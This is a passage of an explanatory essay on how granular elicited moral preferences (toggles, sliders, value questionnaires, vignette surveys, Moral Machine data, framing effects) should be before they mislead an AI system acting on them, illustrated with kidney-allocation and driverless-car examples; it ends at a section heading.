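# How granular should elicited moral preferences be before they mislead an AI system?

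## What granularity means when a person's ethics are recorded

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want, or watching what they choose, and recording the result so that someone else can act on it. Economists and market researchers have long done this for goods and prices. Researchers now do it for moral questions too, because software makes or supports moral decisions, such as which patient should receive a donated organ or whom a driverless car should spare in a crash (the subject of the Moral Machine, an online survey). A system meant to act on a person's ethics needs a record of them, and whoever builds that record must decide how much detail to ask for.

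A record's granularity is how finely it distinguishes considerations, strengths of preference and situations, and how clearly it separates single cases from whole rules. A coarse record might hold five on/off settings. A fine one might hold several hundred answers about invented cases, or pages of principles in the person's own words. More detail is often safer, but people's answers also contain slips, guesses and reactions to wording, and a fine record preserves those along with their convictions.

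Suppose a hospital has one kidney to give. Patient A has two dependent children and would gain 10 years of life from the transplant. Patient B has no children and would gain 15 years. A toggle lets a person switch "give priority to parents" on or off, and a slider lets them set how much priority parents get. In a vignette, a short invented case, they read that the hospital gave the kidney to A and rate how acceptable that was. In a pairwise comparison, they choose between the two patients. In free text, they write how a hospital should weigh having dependent children against years of life gained.

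### From the person to the system's behaviour

A person's ethics influence what the system does through the question, the recorded answer, and the preference model, which is the formula or trained model that turns recorded answers into predictions for new cases. Each of these can lose information about the person's ethics or add information that did not come from the person.

The detail in a recorded moral preference is limited first by what the question leaves out. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney, showing them pairs of patients who differed on up to six attributes. One attribute was the number of dependents, but some participants also cared whether the children were young, which the number didn't show. Four said they needed more information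 to make a firm judgement. A person in that position may fill the gap with an assumption, and may assume something different next time, so the answer partly reflects details that the question didn't give.

The recorded answer contains even less detail. In one pair from those interviews, which closely resembles the example above, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had none and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 interviewees chose A. One of them reasoned that ten years is the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and went by time on the waiting list. If the survey stores only the choice, these two people have identical records. Uncertainty is lost in the same way. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish a person who sees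 strong reasons on both sides from one who sees no reason on either. If the format requires a choice, both must make one, and it may be arbitrary.

The preference model can add beliefs the person never expressed. Suppose it scores each patient by years gained plus some number *c* for every child. A scores 10 + 2*c* and B scores 15, so a person who picks A must value each child at more than 2.5 years. But three of the interviewees considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. The right model for them adds a single bonus *b* for having any children, and choosing A shows only that *b* exceeds 5. Both models fit the answer, but the choice between them can decide a new case. Suppose a parent of four who would gain 10 years competes with a childless patient who would gain 20. The parent wins by 22 to 20 under the first model with *c* at 3, but loses by 16 to 20 under the second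 with *b* at 6.

At the last step, the system has to choose a patient. If the fitted value of *c* is 2.6, patient A scores 15.2 and patient B scores 15. A system that always takes the higher score gives A the kidney every time, as it would if the scores were 40 and 15, so any hesitation that the earlier steps preserved is lost.

### Four separate choices about detail

A record of a person's ethics can be detailed in at least four ways, though people speak of detail as a single quantity. A designer can increase one kind of detail while leaving another near zero.

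The most familiar kind of granularity is the number of considerations a record includes. It might mention only years of life, or add children, waiting time, obesity and criminal history. A record can also split what looks like one consideration. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought waiting time mattered, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of medical urgency, some as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and some thought that those who queue longest should go first. These reasons lead to different choices when a new patient is in greater danger than someone who has waited ten years.

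Granularity also includes the number of levels an answer can have. A toggle has two, and a slider may have a hundred. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) models comparisons with three possible answers: one option, the other, or a tie. Flanigan and Si use four, separating indifference from conflict. Extra levels help only if people's preferences are detailed enough to use them. Many of the kidney interviewees said that assigning weights to features best described how they decided, but in follow-up questions they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. A hundred-point slider would still have required them to give a number.

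Situations can also be described more or less specifically. "Parents should have some priority" gives rough guidance on thousands of cases. A judgment about "A, with two children aged four and six, against B, aged 50" gives precise guidance on one case and leaves similar cases to guesswork. Specific questions reveal exceptions that people forget when they speak generally, but someone then has to work out which details led to the answer.

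The fourth choice, whether the answer concerns one case or the whole rule, receives the least attention and may matter most. A person can prefer A over B in this case and still object to a rule under which childless patients almost never receive a kidney. No amount of extra detail about A and B will reveal that objection. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable because what they imply for one case depends on what the rule does in all the others.

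One response is to ask about the rule's results instead. Zilberstein and colleagues had participants compare long-run outcomes of a heart-allocation policy, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant, and equity, then had a computer find a policy that achieves the preferred mix. They argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends. This seems right for people whose ethics is mainly about results, but it fits others less well. Some of the kidney interviewees wanted to hold patients responsible for past conduct, and others thought it unfair to use certain facts about a patient at all. Those views concern how the choice is made, so they don't fit naturally into a table of outcomes. People also switch between thinking about individual choices and thinking about policy without noticing. When Keswani and colleagues asked participants to describe their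 own decision strategy, many described the policy they would recommend.

### How a record misleads

A record misleads an AI system when the way a person was questioned leads the system to act confidently in a way that person would reject on reflection. A system that notices a close call and refers it to a human may have a poor record, but the record has not misled it. A record also doesn't mislead just because the person's views changed after it was made. The standard is the person's own considered view, so a record can be faithful to someone with terrible ethics.

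A record of someone's ethics can mislead an AI system in two ways. The first is omission, where the record is too coarse. Somebody switches on "give priority to parents" with cases like A and B in mind, and the system then gives a kidney to a parent who would gain one year over a childless patient who would gain 30. The second is false precision, where the record is finer than the person's convictions. If one answer given while tired raised the value of *c* from 2.4 to 2.6, then who gets the kidney depended on a lapse in attention.

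Statisticians call these two errors bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains no matter how many answers are collected, because the model cannot represent what the person cares about. Variance is how much the model would change if the same person answered the same questions on another day. Reducing one tends to increase the other. With eight patient attributes, a simple weighted sum has eight numbers to estimate. Letting every pair of attributes interact, so that having children can count for more when the patient is young, for example, adds 28. Forty answers give five per number in the simple model but just over one in the richer model.

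A realistic number of comparisons is about 40 per participant, the average that Zilberstein and colleagues needed to fit a weighted sum. They also proved that if the only assumption about a person's preferences is that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. A survey that long is impractical, so every usable record has some bias from the assumptions that shorten it. This bias did not seem to hurt the weighted sum much in their study. When they gave language models the participants' written explanations as well as their choices, none of the resulting predictors was more accurate than the weighted sum. That result concerns trade-offs between policy outcomes, where a weighted sum is most plausible. In the kidney interviews, which concerned individual patients, half the participants used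 thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express.

Richer moral thinking may also be noisier to record. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study that repeated its kidney questions, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that people who drew on more features gave less consistent answers. This makes it harder to fit a detailed model to the people who most need one.

It is also easier to notice that a record is too coarse than that it is too precise. A person who reads back a list of five toggles can often see what is missing, but nobody can tell by looking at a weight of 2.6 that it should have been 2.4.

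### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose or endorse, from revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices show. The two often diverge. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while behaviour reflects the constraints of the moment. Researchers sometimes call answers to hypothetical comparisons "revealed", but here picking patient A in a survey counts as a stated preference, because no patient gets a kidney as a result.

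*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives several reasons not to treat what people do as a truer record of their values than what they say. People make choices that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and some want to see others fail. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, and a system that infers preferences from their choices would mistake deprivation for preference. Many different sets of goals can also explain the same behaviour, so an observer must assume something about how rational a person is before inferring anything from it. And conduct is informative only about situations people actually face, which for almost everyone excludes decisions such as who should receive a kidney.

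Stated preferences have no automatic authority either. People may endorse a principle that they do not live by and would not want strictly enforced on them. They may also be bad at putting what they want into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries with real money at stake and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only the choices predicted 74% of the person's later decisions, and one that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. About half the participants communicated better through choices, a quarter did better through instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. When asked which agent should act for them, participants picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance. Lotteries are not moral dilemmas, and judging agents by how well they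 predict later choices is itself a revealed-preference standard. But the experiment suggests that asking people which format suits them is not a reliable way to choose one.

### Preferences that form during the asking

All of this assumes that the person has a view before anyone asks. A rival account, supported by decades of experiments, holds that people often construct their preferences when asked. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of that work, opens with a joke in which a baseball umpire says of his calls that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

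In one experiment in the review, respondents compared two road safety programmes. One would cut yearly deaths from about 600 to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives. According to the explanation Slovic reports, choosing invites people to go with the most important attribute, which is easy to justify, while filling in a number makes them work out a rate of exchange. Answers to the kidney case could differ in the same way between a direct choice and the question "how many years would B have to gain to make the two equal?"

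In some market experiments, similar reversals in choices between gambles disappeared after repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Moral surveys offer nothing comparable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes from this literature that eliciting preferences affects how they form. The kidney interviews, where four of the 20 participants changed a stated opinion while explaining it, support this on a small scale.

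People hold some moral convictions firmly, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this view, on which there is nothing to record until someone asks. Almost all of the interviewees volunteered that race, gender and religion should play no part in allocating kidneys. A milder version fits better. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must work out specific preferences from more basic values. If so, the preferences that people construct when asked are probably mostly the fine-grained ones. A person may already be sure that children matter but have no belief about how many years of life a child is worth, and a survey that asks for the number helps to create it. Reflection then has to include the method of asking. The person would need to see that another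 format might have produced a different number, and say whether they still want the system to act on this one.

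## Toggles, sliders and value questionnaires

The quickest way to record someone's ethics is to ask about a consideration without describing a case, as toggles and sliders do. A value questionnaire turns answers to a page of short items into a value profile, a list of scores for how much the person cares about each of a fixed set of general values. These formats take minutes, and anyone can read the result. But the system or its designer then has to work out what the answers imply for a particular patient or crash, and the person usually doesn't see that step.

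### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes an imagined driverless car with a three-position dial for crashes in which somebody must die. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, every life counts the same, and the car minimises the number of deaths.

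The proposal was a response to a disagreement among ethicists over whether every car should have the same mandatory setting or users should choose their own. Surveys had found that most people approved of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. If governments required all cars to minimise deaths, many people might refuse to use them. If manufacturers chose, the market would push them towards cars that endanger pedestrians. The dial also had a possible legal advantage. A driver who saves himself at a pedestrian's expense can often plead necessity, but a programmer who made the same choice in advance, in no danger, may have no such defence. The dial might restore that defence by giving the choice to a passenger whose own life is at stake.

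Three positions are enough only if it is certain who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues turned the dial into a slider. Its position *x*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight of a stranger's. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of that death and takes the course with the lower result. If *x* is 0.6, the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. At 0.65, the scores are 0.325 and 0.315, so the car goes straight. Few people could say whether they value their own life 1.5 times or 1.86 times as much as a stranger's, but in this case that difference decides whether the car swerves to avoid the pedestrian.

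A different danger at the ends of the slider is that users may choose a more extreme trade-off than they intend. Someone who sets it to 0.95 may only mean "look after me first", but the car would then kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 10% risk to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues thought the law should limit how selfish a setting users may choose, and that a manufacturer who allowed an illegal setting should share the liability.

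Even the dial's middle setting, "impartial", is ambiguous. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because 0.9 is less than 1.8. A car that follows a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, and protects whoever faces the worst risk, swerves. Contissa and colleagues found the second result counterintuitive, but both rules give all four lives the same importance, so a passenger who chose "impartial" has not said which rule they wanted.

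### How a value questionnaire becomes a profile

Value questionnaires cover many more considerations than a dial but usually mention no situation. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the widely used Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure ten basic values, including benevolence (care for the people close to you), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), conformity and power. The European Social Survey has carried a 21-item version since 2002. Researchers also give value profiles to language models to steer the models' answers.

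Respondents read a two-sentence portrait of a person and rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). The German social science institute GESIS sets out the scoring. The researcher subtracts each answer from 7, so that higher numbers mean greater importance, and averages the items belonging to each value. To centre the scores, the researcher then subtracts the person's own mean across all 21 items. Suppose a respondent called Ana has an overall mean of 4.0 after the reversal. Four of her ten values might look like this:

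| Value | What the portraits describe | Ana's answers | Reversed | Score | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Helping people nearby; loyalty to friends | 1, 2 | 6, 5 | 5.50 | +1.50 |
| Universalism | Equal treatment; understanding people who differ; caring for nature | 1, 2, 2 | 6, 5, 5 | 5.33 | +1.33 |
| Conformity | Following rules; behaving properly | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3.50 | −0.50 |
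| Power | Being rich; being respected and obeyed | 5, 4 | 2, 3 | 2.50 | −1.50 |

Suppose Ben also scores 5.33 on universalism, but his overall mean is 5.2 because he finds most of the portraits similar to himself. His centred score is only 0.13. Schwartz centres scores because people use rating scales differently, and because conduct depends on the relative importance of values that people trade off against each other.

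Centring can also remove real differences between people. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that someone who gives every value a low rating may be less guided by values than other people. After centring, a person who answered "very much like me" throughout and one who answered "not like me at all" throughout have the same profile of ten zeros.

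Centring matters less when a record covers only one person. Ana's universalism score is 2.83 points higher than her power score with or without centring, because centring subtracts the same number from both. It matters more when a designer compares people or applies a cut-off such as "treat anyone above 5 as an egalitarian". Ana and Ben both pass that cut-off on their raw scores, although universalism barely stands out among Ben's priorities.

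The number of values in a profile is a choice about granularity. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes values as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many categories as they find useful. His own instruments yield four, ten or 19 values. The 19-value version splits universalism into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature, so it can distinguish an environmentalist from an egalitarian, while the ten-value version averages these concerns into one score.

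The finer version needs more questions. Most people finish the 21 items in two to five minutes, but the items for each value agree only modestly, with an average reliability of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A newer 57-item questionnaire takes four to eight minutes, and its reliability is 0.77 when scored for ten values and 0.72 for 19. The 21-item version has only two items for benevolence, so a single answer can reorder a profile. If Ana had rated the loyal friend one step lower, her benevolence score would fall to 5.0, below her universalism score.

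Adding more items of this kind would not settle the kidney case. Ana cares about equal treatment and about the people around her, but neither score shows whether she would choose the parent. Schwartz deliberately left out situations because the theory treats values as goals that hold across situations. Researchers can add a context by changing the instructions, for example by asking about values at work. A system that chooses a patient from Ana's profile alone has to supply the missing reasoning itself.

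### The Moral Machine: one question asked three ways

A dispute over driverless cars shows how much the format of a question can change the answer. Researchers asked the public whom a car should spare, using forced choices between two options, multiple choice with an option for equal treatment, and sliders.

The forced pairs came from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. Visitors saw a car that could not avoid killing someone and chose which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The pairs varied on nine dimensions: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, high or low social status, pedestrians or passengers, people crossing legally or illegally, and staying on course or swerving. Each session had 13 dilemmas, drawn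 almost entirely from a pool of about 26 million.

To separate the nine influences, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which infers how much each feature matters from people's choices between bundles of features. The method relies on assigning features at random. If the software randomly decides who is crossing legally and who is in the car, these differences even out between young and old groups over millions of dilemmas, so any remaining gap in how often people spare them comes from age. The average marginal effect measures this gap as the probability that users spare characters with a feature minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varied. For age it was 0.49, which means that when users chose between young and old, they spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

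An average marginal effect describes a population, and quite different populations can produce the same number. An effect of 0.10 for social status could mean that every user chooses the executive over the homeless person 55% of the time, or that one user in ten always chooses the executive while the other nine ignore status. The method shows in detail which considerations mattered overall, but 13 answers per session are too few to show much about any individual.

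Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status. This apparent public opinion conflicted with a 2017 rule from a German ethics commission, which said that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child, but they did not say that policymakers should defer to public opinion.

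Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences, because a choice between killing a man and killing a woman doesn't let people say that sex should not matter. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. About half had to choose which group the car should kill, and the rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available.

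These percentages are compatible. The forced question records which way people lean, however slightly, and nearly everyone can lean slightly towards women while thinking that a car should ignore sex. The 87.7% measures how many people leaned that way, not how strongly. Sex had a fairly weak influence in the Moral Machine, where the women might also be the ones crossing illegally.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the equal-treatment option had an unfair advantage because, unlike the other two options, it did not contain the word "kill". Fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they reworded the option so that the car decides "who to save and who to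 kill" without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But as Awad and colleagues point out, the new wording cut the option's share by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It lost its majority on the question of whether to favour people who obey the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

The reply also reported unpublished data from sliders. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could open a page with one slider for each dimension, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. The 585,531 users who moved at least one slider largely confirmed the results of the pairs. They clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and pedestrians crossing legally. On sex, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving, where the pairs had shown only weak preferences, the most common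 position was the midpoint. The one clear mismatch was social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the pairs but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues accepted that the pairs may have picked up a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

The sliders are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Each one started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, calculated from their own choices, so anyone who left it alone was counted as agreeing with the pairs. The researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that people had moved, but people who adjust a number often stop too close to where it began. It is also unclear what users thought they were reporting. The reply treats the sliders as showing how important each dimension should be, while the original paper describes them as a way for users to edit a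 summary of their decisions and report how important each dimension had been. Someone could truthfully report having favoured the young without wanting cars to do the same.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) found a further problem with the word "equally". In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, they argue that people want impartiality, which means only that personal features must not influence the decision. This rules out some reasons but does not settle what the car should do. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can swerve only into a man. It could choose at random, stay on course, or alternate between the two from one crash to the next. None of these rules considers sex, but staying on course kills the woman every time, while choosing at random gives both people the same chance of surviving. If one option kills one person and the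 other kills three, saving the most lives and tossing a coin are both impartial rules.

They tested three of these rules with 102 participants, replacing "treat equally" with inaction, random choice or alternation. Participants took the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant inaction, 67% when it meant random choice and 61% when it meant alternation. The subject of the dilemma mattered more than the rule. Averaged over the three rules, 90% took the impartial option when the people differed by sex, and 74% when the choice was between a doctor and a homeless person. When it was between a child and an elderly person, 41% took the impartial option and the other 59% wanted to save the child.

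| Format | Young or old | Women or men | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pairs (Awad and colleagues) | Strong lean to the young | Weak lean to women | Lean to higher status |
| Sliders (Awad and colleagues) | Clear lean to the young | Equality most common | Equality most common |
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 77% equal | 98% equal | Equality most common |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 61% chose this | 93% chose this | 85% chose this |
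| A named impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% chose this | 90% chose this | 74% chose this |

The samples differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. But support for ignoring sex stays near or above 90% in all three versions that let people say so in words, while support for ignoring age falls from 77% to 41% as the option becomes more concrete. Awad and colleagues had suggested that the formats might draw out different parts of preferences that have not yet settled. That seems plausible for age and much less so for sex. A designer could safely record "ignore sex" from any of these questions that gave people a way to say it. For age, the same public's answers would lead to cars that behave differently depending on whether the question used a toggle, a slider or a forced pair.

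### Why general values predict particular acts poorly

Social psychologists met a similar problem decades ago, when they found that people's attitudes predicted their behavior poorly. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein explained much of this with what psychologists now call the principle of compatibility, which holds that an attitude predicts an act well only if both concern the same action, target, context and time. For example, someone's opinion of taking the bus to work tomorrow predicts whether she will do it much better than her concern for the environment does.

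van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, tested whether moral values follow the same pattern, using three Dutch samples. Among 2,320 members of a national survey panel, they compared how much weight people gave to care and fairness with whether they volunteered and how many hours of informal care they gave to others. They found no significant relationship with either. Among 1,396 people surveyed in May 2020, they compared four general values (group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness) with how closely people said they followed the rules of the first Covid-19 lockdown. The largest effect was 0.15, between fairness and social distancing. This means that people one standard deviation higher on fairness scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher on keeping their distance. Beyond what age, sex and education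 already explained, the four values together accounted for at most another 2.7% of the differences between people.

In the last study, 2,379 panel members answered the same general questions about care and fairness, and others about animals, such as whether society has a moral obligation to promote animal welfare. General values had an effect of 0.07 on how often people ate meat replacements, and animal-specific values had an effect of 0.23. Once both were in the model, the general values added nothing significant. Adding the animal-specific values raised the share of differences the model explained from 5.2% to 9.9%, a clear improvement that still leaves about 90% unexplained. The animal-specific values were almost useless for predicting how often people ate chicken, perhaps because someone who gives up chicken may eat beef instead.

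Van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. People reported their own behaviour, the researchers used shortened questionnaires, and the lockdown sample was mostly young and highly educated. But the effects are in line with earlier research, in which correlations between general moral values and specific acts were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3. TU Delft, where the three authors work, reports that another of their papers reached the same conclusion about aggressive driving.

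A value profile can predict someone's conduct poorly and still be a good record of their ethics. Van den Berg and colleagues divide the path from value to act into four stages: noticing that a value is at stake, judging what it requires, intending to do it, and doing it. Failures at the last two stages often come from selfishness, fatigue or pressure from others, and a system meant to act on a person's considered ethics should not copy those failures.

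Failures at the judging stage are more serious for a record, because a system given the same scores has to make the same judgement. Two people who value care could have identical profiles, yet one will speed to get their mother to hospital and the other will keep to the limit to avoid hurting anyone else. People also rank their values differently in different situations. A civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty may refuse to issue a permit to a friend without due process, but if that friend and a stranger were drowning, he would save his friend first. A system that applied his ranking everywhere would choose between them at random.

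### What coarse settings do well

Coarse settings are quicker and easier to complete. A few toggles take less than a minute and a 21-item questionnaire takes up to five minutes, while comparing 40 pairs of patients or policies takes far longer and requires more concentration.

Coarse settings are also easy to read and correct. Of the Moral Machine users who saw the slider page, more than 99% moved at least one slider. Some of that was probably play, and the starting positions were only rough estimates. But the figure suggests that people will readily correct a record of their preferences when they can read it. On social status, users' corrections showed that they did not stand by a preference their choices had implied. A user can find and fix "favours high-status people" far more easily on a list of nine sliders than in a file of 13 separate choices.

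The strongest argument for toggles is that they let people rule out a factor entirely. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had included race. Its forced choices might well have revealed a racial bias, but this would not show that people want racist cars on the road. When they asked 993 Americans to choose between two whole policies for the cars, 89.9% preferred one based only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also used age, sex and status. The interviewees in the kidney study who ruled out race, gender and religion wanted the same kind of prohibition.

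A preference model fitted to someone's choices will almost never give a feature a weight of exactly zero, even if the person ignored that feature. Suppose someone compares 40 pairs of patients without paying attention to gender. By chance, they will choose slightly more women or slightly more men than the other features explain, and the model may give women a bonus worth a tenth of a year of life. This small bonus decides every case in which the patients are otherwise equal, always in favor of women. More answers would shrink it but not make it exactly zero. A toggle that removes gender from the model makes it zero immediately, and the person doesn't have to answer any comparisons about men and women.

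Even a toggle that tells the system to ignore a factor can leave out something important. Suppose a person switches on "ignore age" in a system that also counts the years of life each patient would gain. A 30-year-old will usually gain more years than a 60-year-old, so the system will still favour younger patients without using age directly. Some people who switch on the toggle would accept this because they object only to treating age as a reason in itself. Others would be appalled because they wanted older patients to have the same chance. The toggle records the same answer for both groups, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to describe the two patients and ask whether the system should favour the younger one.

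## Vignette surveys and the effects of wording and order

A question that describes the two patients is a vignette. A vignette can bring out views that a toggle misses, but someone has to word every detail and put the cases in some order, and both choices can change the answers.

### How a vignette survey works

A vignette survey starts from a base case with gaps. One about kidneys might read: "A hospital gave its only kidney to a patient who [has two young children / has no children], would gain [5 / 10 / 15] years of life, had waited [one year / five years] and [had / had not] damaged their kidneys by drinking." Filling the gaps in every possible way gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases. Software picks a few at random for each respondent, who rates from 1 to 7 how acceptable each decision was.

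Researchers then fit a regression, a formula whose numbers come as close as possible to reproducing the ratings. With invented results, it might be:

rating = 3.0 + 0.8 × (has children) + 0.1 × (years gained) + 0.2 × (waited five years) − 0.9 × (drinking)

Each number is the change in the rating when one detail changes and the others stay the same. Having children adds 0.8 points, as much as eight extra years of life. As in the Moral Machine, random assignment keeps the other details from distorting these estimates. The formula adds the same amount for having children whether the patient would gain 5 years or 15, unless the researchers include a term for the combination of the two.

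Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran four surveys of this kind with about 500 people each. In one, Germans rated a worker's wage on an 11-point scale from "unfairly low" to "unfairly high". The vignettes varied the worker's age, gender, nationality, occupation, experience and salary, and whether they had children. Raising the salary from €4,800 to €13,600 moved ratings about three points towards "unfairly high". Respondents also rated wages as more excessive when the worker was not German. A vignette can pick up this preference without anyone having to state it. Few people would switch on a toggle labelled "foreigners deserve less", and respondents might disown the preference if they saw it written down, as with social status in the Moral Machine.

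Each respondent rated at most eight of the 1,296 wage vignettes, so the results, like the Moral Machine's, describe the group and show little about any individual. One person's ratings are also not independent, because someone who finds one wage too high may find most wages too high. Weeber and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this. A survey meant to record one person's ethics would need many more answers from that person, or vignettes that vary in fewer details.

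### Context, and what people read into it

A single on/off setting for "obey the law" cannot record that someone would smuggle an illegal medicine for their own child but not for a stranger. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how such details affected the judgments of 132 people, using 20 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. Making the people in danger close to the decision-maker, such as family members instead of unnamed hostages, raised support for breaking the rule by 12.2 percentage points. Describing suffering vividly raised it by 10.5 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule raised it by 8.3.

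A record should distinguish a stranger from a family member, because that difference is factual. Vivid descriptions of suffering are harder to classify, because anyone can guess that hostages are terrified. Mentioning their screams may help respondents grasp what is at stake, or it may only push them towards one answer.

Respondents also infer details that the vignette doesn't state. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey found in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018) that calling a country "a democracy" changed people's beliefs about where it was. In the kidney survey, "two young children" suggests a fairly young patient, so someone who seems to favour parents may partly be favouring youth. Random assignment cannot separate the two, because the same words convey both. Stating the patient's age would help, but Dafoe and colleagues found that adding background details corrects only beliefs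 about those details and closely related ones. Stating the age also gives respondents one more thing to react to.

### The same outcome in different words

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording, order or answer options that leave the moral facts unchanged. The best-known example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a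 two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found a similar effect in dilemmas where one group of people or another had to die. Half the participants read versions phrased in terms of saving, and half in terms of killing. The wording strongly influenced their answers, even though the outcomes in the dilemmas were identical.

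Single experiments can exaggerate an effect, and journals may prefer striking results. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles with 49,564 participants, all comparing a positive description with a negative one. The researchers measured the effect as *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. When different people saw each wording, *d* was 0.50. Small studies with weak effects were suspiciously rare, so the researchers added 93 estimated results to stand in for missing ones, which lowered *d* to 0.22.

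Turning *d* into percentage points requires assumptions. Suppose people's approval of an option follows a bell curve, they answer "yes" when their approval passes a fixed threshold, and the wording shifts everyone's approval by the same amount. If 50% say yes under one wording, a *d* of 0.22 means that about 59% say yes under the other, and a *d* of 0.50 means that about 69% do. If 90% say yes under the first wording, a *d* of 0.22 adds only about three points. By the same conversion, the original disease experiment had a *d* of about 1.4, six times the corrected average.

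That average may not apply to a question about kidneys. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a variant of it. The effects also varied much more than chance would explain, so they may be close to zero for some questions and large for others.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from framing effects. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the others. Half the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before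 answering, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on framing were no less affected. A designer therefore can't remove framing effects just by asking people to think carefully.

### The order of the cases

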